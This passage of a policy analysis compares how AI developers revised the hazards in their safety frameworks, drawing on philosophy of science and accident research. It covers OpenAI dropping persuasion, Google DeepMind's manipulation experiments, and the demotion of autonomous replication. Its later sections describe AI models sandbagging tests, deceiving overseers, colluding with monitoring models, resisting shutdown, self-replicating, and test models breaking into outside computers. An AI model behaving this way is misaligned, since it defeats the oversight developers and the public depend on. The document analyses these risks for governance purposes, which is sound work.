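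Frameworks contain all three elements: claims about what models can do, methods for testing those claims, and aims to prevent certain harms. A reader who follows Laudan would expect piecemeal revisions and would check whether a change to one element is justified by the others. For example, a laboratory study might show that a test is misleading, leading the developer to replace the test and then adjust the threshold that depended on it.

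Laudan allows three grounds for calling an aim utopian, and so for dropping it:

- Logic or the laws of nature make it unachievable.
- Its supporters cannot say clearly what it is.
- Nobody can tell whether they have achieved it.

OpenAI's requirement that a Tracked Category be measurable resembles the last of these. Cíntora objects that people can have good reason to pursue an aim they will never fully reach, provided they can get closer to it. They often aim at the ideal because they cannot say in advance how close would be enough. By the same argument, a developer that cannot say exactly when a model becomes dangerously manipulative may still be able to make it less so, and the lack of a clear threshold is a weak reason to stop trying.

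Lugg has a different objection, that "constraint is not justification". What scientists know about the world limits the methods and aims they can sensibly choose, but it does not show that their choices are right. The lack of a test is this kind of constraint on what a developer can promise about a hazard.

Laudan also requires a new aim to keep much of the work that scientists already regard as exemplary. For a framework, this would mean that new criteria have to retain the clearest hazards. Criteria that didn't count help with a pandemic weapon as a hazard would look wrong, however simple and consistent they were. Cíntora asks how much a new aim has to retain and who decides what is exemplary, and Laudan has no precise answer.

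The largest difference from science is that a developer has a stake in which aims it keeps. A physicist loses little by keeping an aim that others think unrealistic, but a developer bears the burden of keeping a hazard on its list and also judges whether addressing that hazard is a realistic aim. Laudan's method lets people lower their aims in the light of experience. This is reasonable when they have no stake in the answer, but risky for developers because a lower aim reduces their own burden.

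### How standards slip

Kuhn, Lakatos and Laudan mostly describe people who know they are arguing about a change, whereas research on accidents often describes people who don't realise that anything is changing.

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas had escaped through it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) traced how engineers at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol had judged those rings since the early flights. The design allowed no damage to the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one. They investigated, calculated that a ring could lose more material and still seal, and accepted the damage. From then on they compared new damage with the damage they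 had already accepted. When they found worse, they analysed it and widened the limit again.

Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. She found that the engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's procedures for assessing risk. Each decision had an analysis behind it, and twenty-four flights had returned safely.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the accident, attacked the reasoning. NASA officials had described a ring that eroded a third of the way through as having a "safety factor" of three. Feynman compared the ring to a bridge built to carry a certain load without cracking. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the bridge has no safety margin, because the design has already failed.

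Vaughan also describes "structural secrecy", in which the division of work and the layers of management keep people from learning what their colleagues know, even if nobody is hiding anything. Specialists pass their conclusions to the level above, and some of their doubts get lost on the way. The evening before the launch, Thiokol engineers argued on a conference call that the weather was too cold for the rings. The most senior NASA officials responsible for the launch never heard of it.

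A safety framework could drift in the same way. Suppose a model scores slightly above the testers' warning level. The testers investigate, find a plausible reason why the score overstates the danger, and report that the model is below the threshold. They then judge the next model against this one. The committee that reads their reports sees a series of models below the threshold, each only a little more capable than the last.

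Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, gave a more general explanation in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured work as movement inside a space bounded by bankruptcy, unbearable workload and accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do things to reduce their workload. Both responses move the organisation towards the accident boundary. People feel costs and workload every day, but they may not find out where the accident boundary is until they cross it.

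Safety measures can make that boundary even harder to see. When a system has several layers of protection, someone can remove one and see no effect, because the others still hold. Whether that was dangerous depends on what people elsewhere have done to the remaining layers. Rasmussen used the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 to show how people who designed ships, ran ports and set timetables could together create the conditions for an accident, although none of them saw how their decisions combined.

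Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, uses the term "practical drift" for the gradual separation of daily practice from written rules. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), he examined how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing 26 people. The helicopter crews, the fighter pilots and the controllers in a radar aircraft had each adapted the official procedures to their own work. This caused no trouble as long as the groups had little to do with one another, but when they suddenly had to coordinate, each expected the others to be following the written rules.

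An AI company's security team might rely on a test that the framework describes but the testing team no longer runs. A later edition of the framework could then remove the test. The developer might honestly say that the edit brings the framework into line with current practice, although nobody had ever decided that the practice was adequate.

### When local adaptation is learning

Rasmussen accepted that people who write rules cannot foresee everything, and that staff who find better ways to work are often right. He noted that even operators of nuclear plants depart from their instructions for good reasons, and that workers can disrupt a workplace without striking by following every rule to the letter. He wanted people to be able to see where the boundary was and to learn how to recover when they got near it, rather than to follow the rules more strictly.

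The first safety frameworks needed adaptation more than most documents because their writers had little experience with the tests they prescribed or the models that would follow. Someone who runs a test fifty times will learn things about it that its designers could not have known. A company that waited to act on those lessons until it had reviewed the entire framework would keep running bad tests.

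Rational change also looks like this, according to Laudan. Lugg adds that scientists seldom settle a dispute with one decisive experiment, and more often narrow their differences gradually in response to criticism and new information. Learning can therefore produce many small, locally sensible steps too, so an outsider can't diagnose drift from those steps alone.

Two conditions seem to separate reasoned revision from drift: people who adapt a rule find out whether the change worked, and someone compares the accumulated result with the original purpose. Testers can meet the first condition for many questions about the tests themselves, such as whether a score is repeatable. They can rarely meet it for the harm, because if a catastrophe happens once in decades, testers learn nothing about it in the years between. The second condition therefore matters more for hazard lists than for most rules.

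Small revisions can add up to a large change. If a developer raised a threshold by 10% at each of eight revisions, the number Anthropic had made by July 2026, the last threshold would be more than twice the first (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), though no single revision would look dramatic. To detect drift, an outsider has to compare the latest version with the earliest as well as with the one before it.

### Six tests

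The tests in the table were selected for this report from the two bodies of work. None of these writers proposed them as a set, and nobody has checked how well they distinguish reasoned revisions from drift. The "revision account" in the last row is the developer's published statement of what it changed.

| Test | What an outsider checks | Main source | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Is the stated ground about the hazard, or about cost and competition? | Popper's demand for a "good reason", as Lakatos reports it | The developer says only that its competitors do not track the hazard. |
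| Consistency | Would the same ground remove hazards that the developer kept? | Popper on deleting inconvenient evidence, in Lakatos | The developer drops one hazard for lack of a good test and keeps another that has none. |
| Foresight | Did the new list anticipate later events? | Lakatos on novel predictions | The developer drops a hazard, and within a year its models cause a serious incident of that kind. |
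| Timing | Did the line move when a model was about to cross it? | Vaughan on the O-rings | The developer raises a threshold after a model reaches it in testing, with no new evidence about the harm. |
| Follow-up | Does a dropped hazard have an owner and a route back? | Kuhn on abandoned problems that return | Nobody has the job of reviewing the hazard, and no stated finding would restore it. |
| Traceability | Can an outsider reconstruct the change? | Lakatos on the public record; Vaughan on structural secrecy | A hazard disappears between versions, and the revision account does not mention it. |

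Popper held that a hypothesis which has survived testing may not "drop out without 'good reason'". For hazards, it is hard to decide which reasons are good. Under the expected-value rule for tracking, cost and competitors' releases can both be good reasons. A developer that gives such a reason fails the reason test only in part, provided it presents the decision as one about priorities and doesn't imply that the hazard has shrunk. It fails outright if it gives no reason, or one that would apply equally well to a hazard of any size.

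The consistency test is probably the easiest to apply, because an outsider needs only the developer's own words. She states the developer's reason for dropping a hazard as a general rule, then applies it to every hazard still on the list. If a developer removes chemical weapons because textbooks already describe how to make them, she checks whether textbooks also describe any of the biological agents it still tests for. The test addresses Popper's complaint that a scientist who may delete any inconvenient observation can defend any system. The developer can answer by pointing to a relevant difference between the hazards, such as how many people each could kill, but that difference then becomes part of the rule, and she can apply it to the rest of the list.

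Foresight takes longer to judge and is easy to game with broad categories such as "malicious use", which covers nearly every future incident. A hazard list should get credit only for the details it specified in advance, such as the type of attacker or the ability involved. Because successful precautions prevent incidents that would have shown a hazard was real, an outsider should also count near misses, results from models tested without safeguards, and incidents at companies that took fewer precautions.

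Revising a threshold just before a model would cross it is suspicious, but the timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Developers learn most about a threshold when a model gets close to it, so honest corrections will also cluster there. If 90% of convenient revisions and 50% of reasoned ones come at that point, someone who starts with even odds should conclude that a revision with this timing has about a 64% chance of being convenient. The direction of the change is more informative. If developers were only correcting errors, some late revisions should lower the threshold.

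The follow-up test is needed because people sometimes abandon a good idea for reasons that seem sufficient at the time, as chemists did with Prout's theory. A developer passes if it names a person or team responsible for the dropped hazard, says how often they will review it, and states what finding would put it back on the list. OpenAI's Research Categories partly meet this test, because the company promises further work on them. But if a category stayed under study for years without a published result, it would be hard to tell whether anyone was still working on it.

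Lakatos thought a scientist could honestly stick with a failing research programme, but he called it "a matter of intellectual honesty to keep the record public". A revision is traceable if an outsider can find the old wording, the new wording, the date and the reason. Mowshowitz's complaint that OpenAI's official change log was incomplete is about traceability. Moving a hazard to a companion document without a notice in the main framework is also a traceability problem, even if the developer's tests stay the same.

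### Conflicts between the tests, and motive

Doing better on one test can mean doing worse on another. Explaining exactly why a biological threshold moved might reveal to an attacker which step of making a weapon has become easier, so a company may have an excellent reason that it can't publish. It could show the reason to an independent reviewer and publish the reviewer's conclusion, but outsiders would still have to take part of the account on trust. Consistency can also conflict with prompt correction. If testers discover that a method is flawed, applying the correction to every hazard may take months, and correcting only the most urgent one leaves the list temporarily inconsistent.

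Counting how many tests a revision passes would therefore be a mistake. A revision with a weak published reason and a clear way to revisit and reverse it may be safer than one with a persuasive reason and no further review, because someone is more likely to notice a mistake. The importance of each test also depends on the change. Consistency and follow-up matter most when a developer removes a hazard, and timing matters most when it moves a threshold.

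None of the tests proves motive. The engineers who accepted the damaged O-rings weren't trying to deceive anyone, yet they would have failed the timing test several times. A company that wanted a shorter list of hazards for commercial reasons could still give a plausible, well-written reason and apply it evenly. Internal messages or testimony might show what its leaders intended, but outsiders seldom have either.

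## Persuasion: dropped by OpenAI, added by Google DeepMind

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. Neither company cited an incident as its reason.

### What OpenAI tracked from 2023

OpenAI (2023) put persuasion on its first list of hazards because models could greatly reduce the effort it takes. A persuasive one-to-one conversation or polished podcast usually takes a lot of human effort, but a model could produce anything up to its own level of skill with almost none. OpenAI therefore graded models by the kind of human persuasion they could match.

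| Level | What the model can match or do | OpenAI's rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect. |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | It would be like hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce for campaigns, biased journalism or scams. |
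| High | A "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections. |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | It would be a powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy. |

Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a model only if the model's risk was rated Medium or lower with safeguards in place. OpenAI put its tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) under persuasion.

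OpenAI called its levels speculative, and the scale has a large gap between Medium and High. OpenAI did not say who would count as a country-wide change agent, so it is hard to see what test result could have moved a model from one level to the other.

### The removal and its critics

In April 2025 OpenAI gave several reasons for taking persuasion off the list. Its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, already prohibited people from using its products to manipulate political views. It said it would keep studying how persuasive its models were and investigating misuse, including influence operations. It argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and pointed to its support for state laws and industry standards on labelling AI content. It also wrote that its framework was for severe harms as it defined them, and that persuasion risks "do not fit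 the criteria for inclusion".

Of OpenAI's reasons, only the claim about severe harm concerns the hazard itself; the others concern who will deal with it and how. OpenAI described the change as handling persuasion outside the framework (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). In practice, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, OpenAI would stop assessing models for this risk before releasing them. A test before release can delay a model, whereas monitoring starts once people are using it and stops only the campaigns that OpenAI notices.

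Mowshowitz had thought the inclusion of persuasion was one of the best things in the 2023 edition, partly because other developers' frameworks lacked it. He accepts that society has to deal with much of the persuasion models are capable of now. But he doesn't see how society could cope with a model at OpenAI's old Critical level, and he thinks High is already too dangerous for the company to leave to others. In his view, OpenAI was treating the hazard as "mundane and reversible" and assuming it would stay that way.

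Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, was more cautious. He told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or covering it under existing usage rules, and that AI's persuasive power in politics was "still a contested issue". Courtney Radsch, a fellow at several policy institutes, objected that the decision ignored context, because persuasion might be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue.

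A safety researcher at another organisation, who spoke anonymously, thought it reasonable for OpenAI to handle malicious persuasion through its terms of service. He argued that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

### Persuasion against the five criteria

OpenAI did not say which of its criteria for a Tracked Category persuasion fails, so an outsider has to work through all five.

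Persuasion probably meets the plausibility criterion. A model might help a government incite violence against a minority, or help fraudsters start a run on several banks. Nobody knows how likely either is, but both are causal paths to severe harm.

Persuasion arguably fails OpenAI's **measurable** criterion, which requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. Researchers can measure whether a conversation changes someone's mind, but no experiment on individuals tracks that potential well. AI self-improvement, which OpenAI kept, is similarly hard to measure by this standard. Testers can check how well a model does research, but that doesn't show how much harm would follow from faster research, and OpenAI itself describes the consequences as "hard-to-predict".

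**Severe.** A manipulated election does not by itself meet OpenAI's bar of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Fraud that took $1,000 from each victim would need 200 million victims to reach $200 billion. Persuasion meets this criterion only if it leads to something more extreme, such as mass violence. Self-improvement also meets it indirectly, because OpenAI's concern is that progress would become too fast for people to oversee. If indirect harm counts for self-improvement, it should count for persuasion too.

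Persuasion meets the **net new** criterion, for the reason OpenAI gave in 2023. Governments have long run propaganda campaigns, but without frontier AI none could hold millions of skilled one-to-one conversations at almost no cost.

Of the criteria, persuasion most plausibly fails "**instantaneous or irremediable**", the only technical ground Mowshowitz could find for the removal. Opinions usually change slowly, opponents can argue back, and voters can reverse a bad decision at the next election. Mowshowitz replies that persuasion could prevent its own remedy, because it might convince the people who would have to stop it not to. For example, a model at the Critical level could presumably convince its users that it was far below that level.

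Cyberattack, which OpenAI kept, has a similar problem at its lower threshold, High. OpenAI says it worries that models will increase the volume of existing kinds of attack and tip the balance against defenders. That increase could happen over months while defenders adapt. OpenAI could answer that victims feel each serious attack immediately, whereas a false belief does its damage later. The difference is real but smaller when the belief leads to a riot or a bank run.

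The argument that persuasion meets the criteria is therefore weak for two or three of them, and OpenAI's decision to exclude it from the Tracked Categories was defensible. But OpenAI explained this decision much less fully than it did the one on self-improvement, which it described in the same document as a "plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable risk".

The criteria also can't explain why OpenAI left persuasion out of its Research Categories, since a hazard can fail the criteria and still belong there. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological weapons there and explained why it could not study them fully. To exclude persuasion on the same basis, OpenAI would have to believe that persuasion has no real potential even to contribute to severe harm, which it never claimed. Parts of the old category survived under other headings. OpenAI lists deception under "undermining safeguards", and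 its definition of long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change" people's beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes settings while interacting with them, and if this would reasonably lead to additional harm at a severe scale. The threshold includes no figure for "severe scale". Google labelled the threshold exploratory and warned that it might change substantially.

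Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the threshold put into practice Google's earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the resulting threat model. The threat model separates process harms, in which a model gets around a person's ability to reason, from outcome harms, such as economic loss, physical injury or damage to democracy. A process harm occurs even if the person does nothing as a result. Google's framework deals only with outcome harms, and the company concentrated on the areas where its experts thought severe harm was "least remote". Google's summary of the threat model names no attacker or sequence of steps, so it is less specific than OpenAI's account of a novice making a biological weapon.

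Google largely agrees with OpenAI about the nature of the hazard. It expects manipulation to do harm more slowly than other misuse and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale campaigns. But it keeps the hazard on its list and uses these points to decide how much protection a dangerous model needs against theft. In September 2025 it recommended the second level on a security scale devised by RAND, a research organisation, for manipulation, and the same level for cyberattack, where it also expected society to adapt. In April 2026 the next version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) kept the wording of the manipulation threshold and raised the recommended security for both hazards to "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

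The threshold came with tests but few new safeguards. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* reports that a Google representative, asked what the company was doing to limit the danger, said it was tracking the capability and had developed new evaluations, including studies with human participants.

### What the experiments found

Researchers already knew in early 2025 that AI could change people's minds. Matz and colleagues had found in 2024 that messages were more persuasive when AI tailored them to a reader's psychological profile. Researchers at Cornell and MIT had used chatbots to get people to question conspiracy theories, which shows that persuasion can also do good. None of this research came close to showing that a model could act as a country-wide change agent.

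*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reviews several stronger results that followed soon after OpenAI's decision. Schoenegger and colleagues found that AI could be more persuasive than people with a financial incentive to persuade. Lin and colleagues found that AI conversations swayed voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, mostly by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that packing answers with facts mattered most, and that personalisation had only small effects. The personalisation finding seems to conflict with Matz's result, although the two teams defined personalisation differently.

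Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants first rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a health supplement from 0 to 100. About a third then read information cards that favoured one side. The others had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of changing their view in a particular direction.

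The researchers gave the model two versions of its instructions. In one, they told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the other, they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. Afterwards, participants rated their view again and had a chance to act on it. In the policy study, for example, they could sign a petition or donate part of a bonus of about £3. The researchers told participants at the end that the petitions, funds and supplements were fictitious.

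Gemini was most effective on investments, where people who had talked to it changed their views more than those who had read the cards and were more willing to stake their bonus. On public policy, it changed more views and got more people to commit to a petition, but did not significantly increase donations. It was least effective on health, where people who talked to the version without manipulative instructions were less likely to become surer of their view than people who had read the cards. Results also differed among the three countries, with India differing most, so results from one country or subject are weak evidence about another.

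In the policy study, Gemini used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its responses when told to, and in 8.8% otherwise. Surprisingly, it was about equally effective on most measures with or without those instructions. People whose conversations included appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their minds, though the study can't show whether those appeals were the cause.

The researchers count any change of belief or behaviour, including one that follows from a good argument, which is why they call their measure "persuasive efficacy". If models persuade mainly by giving facts, a model could score high largely because it is well informed, which is a problem for a threshold that is supposed to detect manipulation. Such a model could still be dangerous if someone used it and chose which facts to leave out, but that is a different danger from the one "harmful manipulation"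 suggests.

Google used this method when it tested Gemini 3 Pro for release in November 2025. It reported that the model was more effective than material made without generative AI but no better than earlier models. It also reported that the model did not reach the score that triggers a closer investigation. In March, Google DeepMind (2026) published a post about the full studies and presented the threshold as a way to track models with such capabilities.

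The toughest comparison between AI and human persuaders came in June 2026, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026). After finding that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people and elite competitive debaters, the researchers tested it against 19 professional canvassers from a UK firm. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 persuasive conversations. The canvassers changed attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI changed them by 5.9 points more.

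The gap was wider for real donations to charity. Canvassers raised these by 6.6 percentage points compared with a control group, while AI raised them by an estimated 16.6 to 26.0 points. The people being persuaded rated the AI higher on all seven mechanisms that the researchers thought might lead someone to give, from stirring emotion to explaining what a donation achieves. But nineteen people from one firm are a small sample of the profession, and text probably takes away some of the advantages of someone used to working in person or by voice.

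Even so, OpenAI's old description of Medium no longer fits. Models are now more persuasive than the randomly chosen person in that description, and also more persuasive than debaters and professional fundraisers. It is impossible to say whether that makes them High, because OpenAI never defined the next step.

### From changed minds to severe harm

None of these results shows that a model could cause thousands of deaths. Participants in an experiment have agreed to hold a conversation and are usually paid for it. But a real campaign has to find people and get and keep their attention, while friends, journalists and rival campaigns tell them something else.

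Suppose a campaign gets 2% of voters to talk with a model, and the conversation persuades one in ten of them to switch candidates, which would be a very large effect. That would change 0.2% of the votes and move the gap between two candidates by 0.4 percentage points, enough to decide a very close election but not most elections. If the rival campaign uses a similar model, much of the effect may cancel out. Even a stolen election would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm only if it led to mass violence or economic collapse.

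Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations. For ethical reasons, they could not cause participants real harm. They studied one person at a time, so their results provide little evidence about groups or whole societies. They tested only text, and only cases where the model persuades people directly, although a propagandist might prefer to have it write thousands of posts.

Biological weapons raise the same ethical problem, and testers there also rely on proxies. But an attacker has to complete certain laboratory steps, so a model that can't help with them probably can't help with the weapon. For persuasion, the steps that tests leave out depend on how millions of people react to one another, which no laboratory can reproduce. Small effects on individuals might fade within a week, or they might spread through friends and family and become much larger.

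### The six tests

OpenAI partly passes the reason test. Its claim about severe harm is a reason about the hazard, but OpenAI made it in half a sentence and gave no argument for it. Google also gave a reason about the hazard and could point to research, though it did not estimate how likely severe harm was or explain how it would come about.

Google has been more consistent than OpenAI. It made the same allowance for social defences for both cyberattack and manipulation, and drew the same conclusion about each. OpenAI dropped persuasion but kept self-improvement, despite its indirect and unpredictable harm, and left persuasion out of its new category for immature hazards. Google has a smaller inconsistency. In 2025 it called its thresholds for both manipulation and misalignment exploratory, but gave that as a reason for leaving only misalignment out of its rules on acceptable risk.

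The timing of OpenAI's decision looks somewhat suspicious. The company had rated its recent models o1 and GPT-4.5 Medium for persuasion, the highest rating at which it could release them, and it published the revision just before releasing o3. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be a troubling trend if companies gave risks lower priority just as AI systems seemed to be "inching up" on them. But OpenAI had published no result that put a model near High, and the same revision removed the Medium level for every hazard. Google's timing was also convenient, because a threshold that no current model reaches places little burden on a developer, and two months later Google reported that its new model was below the new threshold.

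It is too early to judge either company's foresight. OpenAI in effect bet that persuasion would not cause sudden and severe harm, and the experiments do not contradict that. But they suggest that Mowshowitz was right to warn against judging the hazard by early 2025 models, since AI was beating professionals at persuasion within fourteen months. Google will deserve credit for its threshold if manipulation causes serious harm in one of the contexts it tested, such as investment advice.

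OpenAI did worst on follow-up. It promised to keep studying persuasion, but in its framework it named nobody responsible for the hazard, set no date for a review and did not say what finding would lead it to restore the hazard. In May 2026 it set risk tiers for harmful manipulation in a companion document but left its main list of hazards unchanged. Google has an active research programme and repeated its threshold in the next version of its framework.

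*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would argue for such things as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT models almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, without any tricks. The test measures whether a model is willing to try, not whether it would succeed. Still, OpenAI had the better safeguard against this kind of misuse despite having dropped the hazard, and Google released a model with hardly any safeguard after adding it. This result makes OpenAI's claim that it could handle persuasion outside its framework look more credible.

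OpenAI mostly passes on traceability because it announced the removal of persuasion, explained it in the framework and included it in the change log. It did not explain what would happen to the deception and social engineering tests it had run under persuasion. Google's 2025 framework gave only the numbers and dates of earlier versions, so readers had to learn what was new from the blog post by Flynn and colleagues. Google began listing changes in the framework in April 2026.

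### Could both decisions be rational?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind could reasonably reach opposite decisions about persuasion from the same evidence. A hazard is worth tracking when the expected loss that tracking would avert (p × L × r) exceeds the cost of tracking (c). Suppose both companies think there is a 1% chance each year of a manipulation campaign that does $200 billion of damage, for an expected loss of $2 billion, and that tracking would cost each of them $20 million. If OpenAI believes its bans and monitoring already prevent most of the harm a company can prevent, it might expect tests before release to avert only 0.5% of the loss. Tracking would then be worth $10 million, less than it costs, and OpenAI should stop. Google DeepMind should start tracking if it believes the tests would avert 3%, or $60 million. These numbers are made up, but the companies' statements fit the pattern.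 Both companies say that the harm would be slow and that society can resist it, but they disagree about how much a developer can add to that resistance.

OpenAI and Google could also agree on every estimate and still reach different decisions, because their rules differ. OpenAI excludes a slow and reversible harm from its Tracked Categories, however large it is, while Google would give the same harm lighter protection.

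A difference in rules does not show whether either rule is good. OpenAI can't justify removing persuasion just by citing criteria it published in the same document. In 2023 it gave damage to elections and democracy as its reason for the High and Critical levels, but two years later it did not explain why such damage no longer qualified. A company could reasonably limit its framework to deaths and enormous financial losses. That would be a judgement about which harms matter most, and new experiments on persuasion could not show it to be right or wrong.

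OpenAI's argument that society should handle persuasion is stronger, but it supports moving persuasion to the company's Research Categories and publishing the findings, rather than dropping it. Schools, election officials and journalists can prepare for more persuasive models only if someone tells them how persuasive the models have become, and a developer can find that out before anyone else. OpenAI could have warned them this way without committing itself to hold back a model.

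## Autonomous replication and loss of control before and after the 2026 incidents

In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of hazards entirely. It also split "model autonomy", another hazard from 2023, into parts and kept only one as a Tracked Category.

When developers consider persuasion or biological weapons, they usually picture a human attacker using the model as a tool. The hazard of model autonomy is that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. Developers have listed versions of this hazard as autonomous replication, deceptive alignment, misalignment, sabotage and loss of control, and testers look for different behaviour under each name. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers, so the earlier revisions can now be compared with events.

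### Why replication came first

To replicate on computers its developer doesn't control, a model would have to get hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), rent or steal computers, find money to pay for them, and evade people who try to shut it down.

Anthropic's 2023 policy treated early signs of autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Testers gave a model tasks that each covered a small part of autonomous replication, and a model that succeeded at about half of them would count as showing early signs. The policy discussed a higher level for a model that could replicate in the real world and survive there indefinitely.

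In October 2023 OpenAI said that a new team called Preparedness would lead its work on tracking risks, including autonomy. Its first framework, two months later, rated a model High if it could survive and replicate when a person gave it a strategy. A model was Critical if it could do so with minimal instruction, or if it could escape despite the security measures of the time. OpenAI reasoned that such a model would be very hard for people to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, had a similar threshold for a model that acquires resources and uses them to run more copies of itself.

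Replication was a sensible choice for a first list of hazards. Testers can divide it into steps and try each one, and it marks the point at which the simplest remedy, switching the model off, stops working. But focusing on replication assumes that a dangerous model would leave the company. A model could also do a lot of damage from its developer's own computers, where it already has fast hardware and access to other systems, and where the developer pays for its computing.

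### Three demotions in six months

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's safety framework replaced the trigger with a checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it more and prepare safeguards faster, but stronger safeguards no longer followed automatically. Anthropic saw the checkpoint as a step towards automated AI research, which now had its own thresholds, and towards other abilities such as replication.

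There is a good argument for using one general test to rule out both dangers. Replication depends mostly on general skills, so a model that can't finish an afternoon's programming almost certainly can't keep itself running on rented computers. Once a model passes the checkpoint, however, the general test can't show whether it can replicate, and version 2.0 had no threshold for replication itself.

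In February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced autonomy with deceptive alignment in its framework. Testers had previously assessed whether a model could survive outside the company. The new thresholds depended on whether a model understood its own situation well enough, and could act stealthily enough, to undermine human control if nobody added safeguards. Google proposed automatically monitoring the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In September 2025 it widened the category to misalignment, which also included models that interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

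OpenAI went furthest in April 2025, when it split model autonomy into five. AI self-improvement stayed a Tracked Category. The other four became Research Categories, which OpenAI defines roughly as follows:

- **Long-range autonomy:** without human direction, the model carries out a long series of actions that amounts to a threat at the High level, such as a cyberattack.
- **Sandbagging:** the model behaves so differently on tests than in real use that the results mislead the testers.
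- **Autonomous replication and adaptation:** the model survives, copies itself, resists shutdown, gathers resources and commits crimes that add up to severe harm, without using abilities that a Tracked Category already covers.
- **Undermining safeguards:** the model deceives its overseers, colludes with other models that monitor it, or sabotages the code meant to control it.

OpenAI said that its Tracked Categories were established areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards", and that it was still developing threat models and tests for the other categories.

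Three developers demoted replication within about six months, which could mean that they learned the same thing or that they copied one another. Learning seems more likely, because a company that was only copying would probably have adopted its competitor's new category too. Instead, Anthropic chose a general checkpoint, Google chose deception, and OpenAI chose a set of topics for research. All three kept a threshold for automated AI research, so they agreed more about what to keep than about what to do with the rest.

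### The missing pathway

The main objection to OpenAI's split is that it demoted hazards because nobody had worked out a causal path to harm. Requiring a known path is reasonable for biological weapons, where experts know the steps and can ask which ones a model makes easier. But a capable model working against its developer might take steps that no analyst had thought of. This is Kyle Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives, and it makes the lack of a known path weak evidence of safety.

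Sandbagging fits OpenAI's criteria worst. OpenAI asks whether a hazard leads to severe harm and whether testers can measure it. Sandbagging does no damage by itself, but it makes every other measurement less reliable. If a model hides its skill at biology, testers may put it below the biological threshold, and OpenAI may then release it without the safeguards it needs. Sandbagging is also hard to measure because the model is hiding the ability being tested. A hazard like this will probably keep failing the criteria however dangerous it becomes.

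Another problem with the definition of replication is that it covers only models that do severe harm without using a tracked ability. To keep running on other people's computers, a model would probably have to break into some of them, which would use a tracked ability, cyberattack. OpenAI may have excluded such cases to avoid counting the same danger twice, but the exclusion leaves only the least plausible cases of replication and makes the hazard look less mature than it is.

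In OpenAI's defence, a threshold with no test behind it would have given people false confidence. Testers in early 2025 could make a model sandbag by telling it to, which shows that the behaviour is possible but gives little evidence of how often it happens unprompted. OpenAI also kept these hazards in its framework, which it did not do for persuasion. Dividing the hazards into two groups is easier to defend as a judgment about the quality of the tests than as a ranking of the dangers, but OpenAI ranked them in practice by committing to safeguards for one group and research for the other.

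### Anthropic's return to the hazard as sabotage

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, from February 2026, listed sabotage by misaligned models. In this threat model, people in an organisation rely on an AI and give it wide access, and the AI uses that access to make a later catastrophe more likely. For example, it might corrupt the results of safety research or hide a weakness in important code. The AI does not have to leave the company or cause a catastrophe directly.

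Anthropic thus returned to the general concern but not to the 2023 scenario of a model that escapes and supports itself financially. As in the Cleopatra example, restoring the belief did not require restoring the old details. Version 3.0 came sixteen months after version 2.0.

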